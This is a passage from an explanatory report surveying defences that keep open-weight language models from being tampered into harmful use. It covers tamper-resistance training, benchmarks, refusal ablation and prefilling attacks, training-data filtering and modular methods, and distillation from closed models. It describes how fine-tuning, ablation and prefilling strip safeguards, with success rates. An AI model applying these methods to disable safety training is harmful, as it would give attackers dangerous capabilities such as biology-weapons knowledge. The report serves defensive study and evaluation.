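A software error explains much of the difference. Fine-tuning feeds examples to a model in a shuffled order, and the result can depend on that order. The team believed it was testing TAR on new orders, but a standard software library had overridden the team's settings, so the tests only used orders already used in TAR's training. With the error fixed, the defence held consistently for about 500 fine-tuning steps and became erratic after that. The team also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained hazardous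 material, which had left the models vulnerable to certain prompts, so it cleaned the data and retrained them.

Outside researchers had noticed both symptoms. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR with the original code. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, with a different random shuffle each time. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score only to about 45%. In the retest, the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%. The attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so the results refute the claim about thousands of steps but not the later claim about 500 steps.

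### Other ways to build resistance

Some methods reroute or scramble the internal signals that harmful requests produce. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains a model until its signals for harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, so that the model can't continue towards a harmful answer. RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in *Representation Noising* (2024), pushes those signals towards random noise. Rerouting holds up well against jailbreaks but poorly against changes to the weights. In the comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against a rerouted model after fine-tuning, a worse result than for ordinary refusal training. How well RepNoise works depends heavily on the random seed. Under one attack setting in *Representation Noising*, the defence survived three passes through the harmful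 data with one seed and failed within a single pass with another.

Latent adversarial training also works on internal signals, but it uses them to simulate an attacker. During training, the developer disturbs the signals in ways that make the model more likely to misbehave, and teaches it to behave well anyway. Many different attacks might disturb the signals in similar ways, so developers hope this also prepares the model for attacks nobody thought of. A related method, ReFAT, simulates refusal ablation specifically. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included one model trained with each method in *TamperBench*, a large comparison, and found no general improvement from either.

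Self-destructing models are trained so that fine-tuning them to give harmful answers also ruins their general abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a leading example called SEAM. The gradient for a task shows which small change to the weights would most increase the model's error on it, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions, so a step that makes the model better at harmful answers should make it worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker could end up with a model that agrees to help but is no longer competent to do so. This defense works only if the attacker follows the gradient for harmful answers.

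A fourth family of methods tries to slow the attacker down. Fine-tuning changes the weights in steps that reduce the model's error, and progress can be slow when the error curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Earlier work measured this difference by the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Under idealised assumptions, each step multiplies the squared distance to the attacker's goal by at most 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 1,000, the squared distance is guaranteed to fall to about 37% of its original value or less after 1,000 steps. This is only the minimum progress, and a real attack may go much faster.

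*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the landscape around the released weights must also be nearly flat for harmful data. Its method, BECON, aims for both a high condition number and flatness, and flatness mattered more in the paper's tests. A model fine-tuned on ordinary data with 20% harmful examples mixed in gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%.

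### What happens as the budget grows

Someone who has the weights can train for longer. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of longer training by fine-tuning defended versions of Llama 2 7B on purely harmful data. The table shows the percentage of answers that a moderation model classified as harmful after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
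|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

After five passes, BECON looks like a near-complete defence and TAR a poor one, but after 100 the choice of defence hardly matters. RepNoise does worse than BECON at 10 passes and better at 20, so if a paper reported only one pass count, its ranking of the methods would depend largely on which one it reported. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their own method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

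Delay can be more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses how long the training runs. The mixed-data experiment resembles that situation, which may be why BECON did so well in it. Such methods may therefore protect closed models better than open-weight models, even though researchers designed many of them for open-weight ones.

BECON also helped a model keep dangerous knowledge suppressed. After ordinary unlearning (training a finished model to lose certain knowledge), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of biology weapons questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Retraining on just 60 relevant samples raised this to 63%. With BECON added, the same retraining raised it only to 36%. That is a large improvement, but 60 samples is a very small amount of retraining data.

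### TamperBench

Teams that propose defences have tended to choose their own attacks, models and measures. According to Hossain and colleagues, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result confirmed by independent testing is several hundred. *TamperBench*, their attempt at a common test, covers 21 open-weight models, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B with a defence built in.

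The team tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident, deliberate harmful fine-tuning, and interference with internal signals. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging. A score between 0 and 1 measured how fully and convincingly the resulting model answered harmful requests. The search only accepted configurations that lowered the model's score on a hard general knowledge exam by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, the search could produce models that complied with every request but retained little knowledge, as with one Qwen model whose exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

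For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, a larger reduction than competing methods achieved. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge exam, compared with 45% for the original. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The drop was much larger than the 10.6 points reported in TAR's own paper, which used an easier exam.

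The team also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without seriously reducing the model's abilities. It then tested two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, against the kind of weaker attacker that some of the defences' designers had in mind. This attacker trained the model for at most 64 steps on data of which only 2% was harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, no configuration of either defence brought the score below 0.82.

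In February 2026, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in their abstract. The extended version, for a conference in August, no longer does so and reports that current defences largely fail. The benchmark provides little evidence about the very large models that now matter most. In preliminary tests, two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as small ones, and nobody has shown that a defence becomes stronger as models get larger.

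### Attacks that need no training

Researchers designed TAR, RepNoise, SEAM and BECON to withstand fine-tuning. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that involve no training, refusal ablation and prefilling, on models protected by SEAM and TAR. In prefilling, the user supplies the opening words of the model's answer so that it has already begun to comply. According to the abstract, the attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the set of harmful requests.

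Refusal ablation was by far the stronger of the two. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to three standard sets of requests before and after refusal ablation.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

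SEAM offered little protection, as expected, because only fine-tuning triggers its defense. TAR did better, although its starting rate on HarmBench was 29%, well above the "below 10%" stated in the abstract. It was also the most damaged model at the start, scoring 47% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% for the original model.

These figures favour the attacker because the team tried 96 variants of the ablation and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. This is realistic for someone with a private copy, but it overstates what a single altered model would do. With one variant chosen in advance, success on BeaverTails was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. The paper also gives two figures, 33% and 77%, for what it describes as the same full search against TAR on HarmBench, so TAR's apparent strength there is uncertain, while the result for SEAM is much more reliable.

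*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reached a similar conclusion with other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into the main training run. The attacks, again refusal ablation and prefilling, substantially increased harmful answers. Prefilling was combined with a malicious system prompt. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal signals and weights before release, because anyone who hosts a model privately can interfere with all three.

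Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which borrows TAR's central idea but simulates a different attacker. In each round, ART removes refusal from a copy of the model at the layer where removal does the most damage, then adjusts the original weights so that the altered copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers. It also trains the unaltered model to keep refusing.

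On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART reduced the success rate of refusal ablation from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but had no effect on fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. TAR and ART together did best overall, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and ablation 67%.

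### Why a defence against one attack misses another

These methods train a model to resist the attacks included in its training. Early versions of TAR, for example, failed against a two-stage attack that began with ordinary data and moved on to hazardous data. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to training, the biology score after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch a known weakness, but a patch helps only if it is made before the model is released.

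A defence may also make one kind of attack harder without removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. Qi and colleagues found that attacks on TAR often began with a sudden jump in error, apparently because the first updates were so large that they damaged the model. Attackers who kept training stable in the opening steps avoided the jump and recovered most of the biology score. Even fine-tuning on harmless material that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored the score. In a model protected by RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. Harmless data can't have taught either model the dangerous material, so that material must still have been in the weights.

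Refusal ablation exploits the same fact without fine-tuning, so it avoids the step that TAR and SEAM make difficult. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge, which is why data filtering is an attractive alternative.

The defender is also at a disadvantage because it must prepare for every plausible attack before release, while the attacker can study the finished model and needs only one attack that works. A safeguard that holds up on average still helps against accidental weakening, but it helps much less against a determined attacker, who will target its weakest point.

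### What a fair claim has to state

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to how safes are rated. One common rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover an hour-long attack or explosives, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" does not specify the attacker's tools or time, so a buyer, or a regulator who makes tamper tests a condition of release, cannot make the same judgment.

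A claim that a safeguard resists tampering should first state how many training steps, how much data and how many attempts the attacker is allowed. The number of attempts matters because chance strongly affects the result, and an attacker can repeat the same training run and keep the most harmful model. When Qi and colleagues repeated RepNoise's original tests with the data shuffled, the worst of five runs was nearly as harmful as an undefended model at two of the three attack strengths.

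Tests of these defences should cover a range of attacks and report the worst result as well as the average. The first TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations on one approach with one dataset. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and largely broke the defence, so it barely affected the average. The tests should also include attacks designed to break the particular defence, because developers soon start to train for a fixed list.

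Finally, a claim of tamper resistance must include how much ordinary ability is lost, both in the released model and in the attacked one. Loss in the released model affects every honest user. Loss in the attacked model shows whether the attacker ended up with anything useful, which a self-destructing model is meant to prevent. One benchmark is not enough to measure either loss. The second version of TAR's biology model passed the original tests, but Qi and colleagues found that it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

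By this standard, a fair claim for the published TAR would be roughly that it kept a model with 8 billion parameters near chance on biology weapons questions through most of 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically of 500 steps. Six of the attacks restored more than half of the correct answers, and the most effective one restored nearly all the correct answers the undefended model could give. The defence also lowered the model's score by 12.6 points on one general knowledge exam and by about 27 on a harder one, and the original tests did not cover attacks that work without fine-tuning.

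## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the released weights

Tamper-resistance training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and is meant to make it hard to reach. A developer can instead remove dangerous text from the training data, so that the model never learns what the text contains. Both kinds of model may give equally useless answers to a question about pathogens, but an attacker who tampers with the model trained on filtered data has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable data, computing time and some skill.

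Unlearning trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge. The model then does badly on tests of that knowledge, much as a model trained on filtered data would, but a little fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back. Researchers therefore compare filtering and unlearning mainly by how much fine-tuning each can withstand.

### How Deep Ignorance screened its training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a team mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models from scratch on the same body of text, with and without material relevant to biological weapons. As a stand-in for dangerous information, the team used expert knowledge that is related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

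The full filter first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had taken from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with two or more of the terms went to a classifier, which estimated how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge and removed it if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, for example, might contain the terms but pass the classifier. The term search alone cleared about 92% of documents, so few needed the classifier, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

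In practice the team mostly used the cruder first stage, the word search. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which included more high-quality and specialised text. In the main phase, the team removed every document that the word search flagged from both filtered versions, 8.4% of the total. It did the same in the final phase for the "strong" version, removing 9.4% of the documents. For the "weak" version, it used the classifier in the final phase, so it removed only 5% and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had approved.

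Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. The team tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. It found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so it dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format that never shows the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model in the ordinary format, but circuit breaking, a defence added after training, lowered scores further.

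O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But the models were weaker than others of their size, and the team acknowledges that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

### What 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning did

The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. EleutherAI's blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, explains that the exam questions came from the same kind of papers, so the attack closely matched the test. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, all added after the main training run, had failed within several hundred steps.

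In this work, a model counts as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. A model can meet that standard even if it regains much of the knowledge the filter kept out. EleutherAI therefore claims resistance rather than robustness, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

Harmless fine-tuning gave clearer evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so those weights still contained the biology knowledge. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores.

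O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the papers used in the fine-tuning attack to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the data for the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject, even from false biology, to guess better.

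O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. When other teams trained models without toxic text, those models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered text.

### Removing words instead of documents

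A document filter must either discard a whole article on farming because of one paragraph about infectious disease, or keep both. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show much dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

The researchers first used interpretable features inside a larger model to mark medical words, then trained a small classifier on those marks. In one version of the method, the model being trained could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced the tokens. Both versions preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

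Rathi and Radford's main result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the version with placeholders, at 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated that an unfiltered model could predict it equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

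The 7,000-fold figure is less exact than it looks, because it appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and if training data grew in proportion, the largest took only roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. The slowdown did grow steadily with model size, so there is better support for that trend than for the exact figure.

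It also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times more effort. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers and measured how many tokens each needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many as one treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, while the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

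In these experiments, refusal training worked better after placeholders had replaced the medical words, even though a model might seem to need some knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. The resulting model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine careful filtering with refusal training, but one test on consumer health questions is weak evidence that this would work for weapons.

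### How cheaply retraining restores what was missing

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands at little extra cost, and the 305 million tokens involved are about 0.06% of what the models read in training. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The benchmark and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and material that is actually dangerous would probably be harder to assemble.

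In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run of the Deep Ignorance attack costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has the data. They then tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Most of the relevant data in this field is public, and developers usually release the models with open weights.

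The team trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, without viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, with little change on other proteins. Retraining on the omitted proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

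The amount of retraining needed also depends heavily on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. After retraining on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The Deep Ignorance attack used about 3,000 times as many tokens. Part of the difference probably comes from what each team measured, since a model can get better at predicting journal articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas Deep Ignorance asked about specific facts.

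DETER filters the training data and uses the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, with one extra training step after every 50 ordinary ones. Recovering the missing knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens of retraining, 20 times as much as with filtering alone, and the model's performance on general text changed little. The increase was only threefold in a smaller model with 113 million parameters, so the method may become more useful as models grow. However, 2.1 million tokens is only 0.01% of the larger model's training data.

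### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering produces one reduced model. A company that also wants a full version for vetted biologists, and another for security researchers, would have to repeat an expensive training run for each. It would save most of that cost if it could train once and store knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part of the network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserved a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. For text labelled with that subject, the training program updated only the reserved part. For text confidently labelled as harmless, it switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. Text with no clear label could update the whole network. After training, the team set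 the reserved weights to zero.

The team used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. Models trained on data from two document filters needed 85 million and 92 million. Relearning therefore took about seven times as much fine-tuning after filtering as after unlearning, compared with 1.5 times in Rathi and Radford's larger model. Filtering worked better in both studies, but by different amounts. SGTM also slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

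### Which weights GRAM updates

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio and Anthropic collaborated on their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). Each layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment on real text, each module was a tenth as wide as the core.

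The output of a layer's block is the sum of whichever parts are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here h_in is the signal entering the block and h_out the signal leaving it. E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. What happens to the modules during training depends on the label of the text:

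| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one module chosen at random | All the parts in use |
| Labelled as a sensitive subject, such as virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the shared weights only some of the time |
| Unlabelled | The core and every module | All of them |

The random module in the first row trains the core to work well with or without a module. In the second row, the developer chooses how often to update the shared weights. Updating them more often makes the model better at virology but stores more of that knowledge outside the module. In the main experiment, they were updated on half of the sensitive batches.

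After training, the developer deletes the virology module and the rest of the model keeps working. For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module rather than just switch it off, because anyone with the weights could switch it back on.

### The experiments and their yardstick

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios, which compare a model with an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its error on virology text falls to 2.4 at step 50,000 and to 2.0 by the end. If a model without its virology module has an error of 2.4, it predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training, so its compute ratio is 50,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that it predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

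In the first experiment, the team trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Without the module for stories about deadlines, the model scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.64 for a model trained with those stories filtered out. On the topics the team kept, the average score was 0.95 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering.

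The second used 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text and code, and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The team compared GRAM with filtering, with MaxEnt, and with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a filtered model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its guesses as evenly as possible over the next words of unwanted text. Roland and colleagues give these average compute ratios:

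| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before the attack, MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens then closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the MaxEnt model and the ordinary model. The same attack closed about a fifth of the gap for GRAM and a tenth for filtering. MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge, while the other methods had kept most of it out of the remaining weights.

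An attack with half a million tokens is small, though, roughly 1/600 the size of the one in Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues expect someone with much more data or computing power to recover some of the missing knowledge, even from a filtered model.

The third experiment tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only virology. The ratio for the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest GRAM model to 0.42 in the largest. After hostile fine-tuning, the ratio rose to 1.09 in the smallest model, slightly better than the ordinary model, but only to 0.45 in the largest. Filtering produced almost the same pattern.

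The second trend makes the large models look better than they are. The attack used the same half-million tokens at every model size, while the training data grew in proportion to the model, so the attack on the largest model was about a hundred times smaller relative to its training data. The two largest sizes also had only one run each, and the largest GRAM model scored an anomalous 1.5 on virology, which the team attributes to its settings.

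### A reduced model for the public

With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before an open-weight release. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers and offer it to vetted users.

Fable and Mythos, by contrast, share the same weights. If Anthropic trained a future model with GRAM, people who downloaded the public version would get weights without the module, and removing the model's refusals would not restore it.

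Other methods allow the same arrangement. In the comparison above, adapters did about as well as GRAM, so a developer could publish a filtered model and keep the adapters private. But GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on together. Virology scored 0.95 with all four modules in use and 0.78 with all four adapters. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a full one, and they found that a developer could restore the missing material without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the knowledge out of the weights altogether and letting trusted users of a closed service look it up in a restricted database.

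### When the user supplies the missing text

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Someone with a private copy of such a model could supply the missing information by attaching a search tool.

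If a search can find the text, the user could read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. A capable model might still explain a paper that the user could not follow, or combine information from several papers. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the supplied text, but an attack combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence the team tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

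### Cybersecurity and programming

GRAM's averages hide large differences in how well it removes each subject. When the team kept only the virology module in the 800-million-parameter model, the compute ratio fell to 0.07 for Lisp and 0.65 for nuclear physics, but only to 0.76 for cybersecurity. That means the model, without its cybersecurity module, still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the ordinary model did after about three-quarters of its training.

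The likely reason is that the core had already learned from large amounts of ordinary code and scientific writing. The test used research papers, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could break into a computer. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing it, so removing enough code to keep a model from finding flaws would probably ruin it for programmers. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question for data filtering, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that there may be no way to separate some abilities cleanly from general knowledge. Leaving knowledge out therefore looks more promising for biology than for hacking.

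Removing virology knowledge may also make a model worse at related subjects. In DETER, suppressing medical knowledge reduced the model's performance in biology more than in general knowledge. People who develop vaccines or treat infections may find a reduced model less useful, and without access to the full version they have to accept that or retrain the reduced model themselves.

### Imperfect labels

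All these methods depend on sorting an enormous amount of text correctly. Shilov and colleagues calculate that the Deep Ignorance classifier had a precision of 44% when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A looser setting would keep more useful text but let more hazardous text through. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Stricter filtering could compensate if the model was large enough, but it would somewhat weaken the model's other abilities.

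GRAM works better than filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology through as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of this text because it already handles similar text. GRAM's advantage shrank after hostile fine-tuning, when the ratio was 0.76 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The team also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same kind of document.

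Filtering might fail even if every document were labeled correctly. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered clues, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that any reasonable filter would approve. Larger models may be better at this. Filtering has so far become more effective as models grow, but Rathi and Radford warn that it might become less effective once a model can learn a subject from the few samples that slip through.

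### Larger models and other developers

Although the compute ratio fell as models grew, Roland and colleagues note that their larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A score of 0.42 at 5 billion parameters means that the model matches a 5-billion-parameter model that has finished 42% of its training, and such a model knows far more virology than a fully trained one with 50 million parameters. Public safety depends on the absolute level of knowledge, so a very strong model with the dangerous knowledge removed could still be more dangerous than a weak model with it left in.

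The largest open-weight models have about 600 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they carry out tasks, and did not include the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

OpenAI has already used filtering for gpt-oss, and other developers have reported removing harmful content. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies they examined had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether a published model lacked the dangerous knowledge.

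A developer also has to choose these methods before or during the main training run. They do not affect weights that are already public, and a closed lab that adopts them changes only its own models. A company that sells access to a full model loses little by publishing a reduced version, but a developer that publishes everything it trains would have no model with the omitted knowledge. Even a well-filtered release offers limited protection if another developer publishes an equally capable model that has that knowledge.

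## Limiting what open-model developers can take from closed models

A company that filters its own training data does not control the data that other developers use, some of which comes from closed models. Anyone with an account can ask Claude or ChatGPT thousands of questions, save the answers, and train another model on them. Safeguards mostly check whether each answer would help someone do harm, and it is much harder to tell what another model could learn from thousands of harmless answers.

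### What permitted answers can teach

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless-looking answers that had passed a closed model's safeguards. On hazardous chemistry tasks, this training closed about 40% of the gap between the original open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

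The researchers call their measure performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here m is a model's score on the test. W is the weaker, open-weight model before the extra training, F is the same model afterwards, and S is the stronger closed model without its restrictions. A PGR of 0 means the training did not help, and a PGR of 1 means the open-weight model matched S's score.

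In a hypothetical example, an open-weight model scores 30 before training and 50 after, while the closed model scores 80. Training has closed 20 points of the 50-point gap, so the PGR is 0.4. If the open-weight model had instead risen from 70 to 74, the PGR would also be 0.4. Because the PGR measures only the share of the closed model's lead that training passed on, the scores are needed to judge how capable the new model is.

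The 40% figure is approximate. It comes from eight tasks and from models that are now old, mainly Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another language model graded the answers. Its grades matched human experts' preferences between pairs of answers 88% of the time, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted in good answers.

The gain increased with the closed model's ability and the amount of training data. If the same is true of current models, a closed model's harmless answers become more useful to other developers each time the model improves.

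Training on harmful answers worked even better, so the safeguards held back some of the most useful material. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that current safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. To hold back the rest, a company would have to refuse many ordinary chemistry questions from students and working chemists.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in biology and cybersecurity, where a model trained on a frontier model's answers can help with dangerous tasks even when those answers contain little about the subject. It gives no figures, and it is not independent confirmation because several of Kaunismaa's co-authors work at Anthropic.

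### How one model learns from another

This kind of training is a form of distillation, in which the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer collects questions, records the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student to imitate the rest. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

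Open-model developers also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach is attractive because the expensive model has to answer a hard question only once, and the developer can then reuse the answer.

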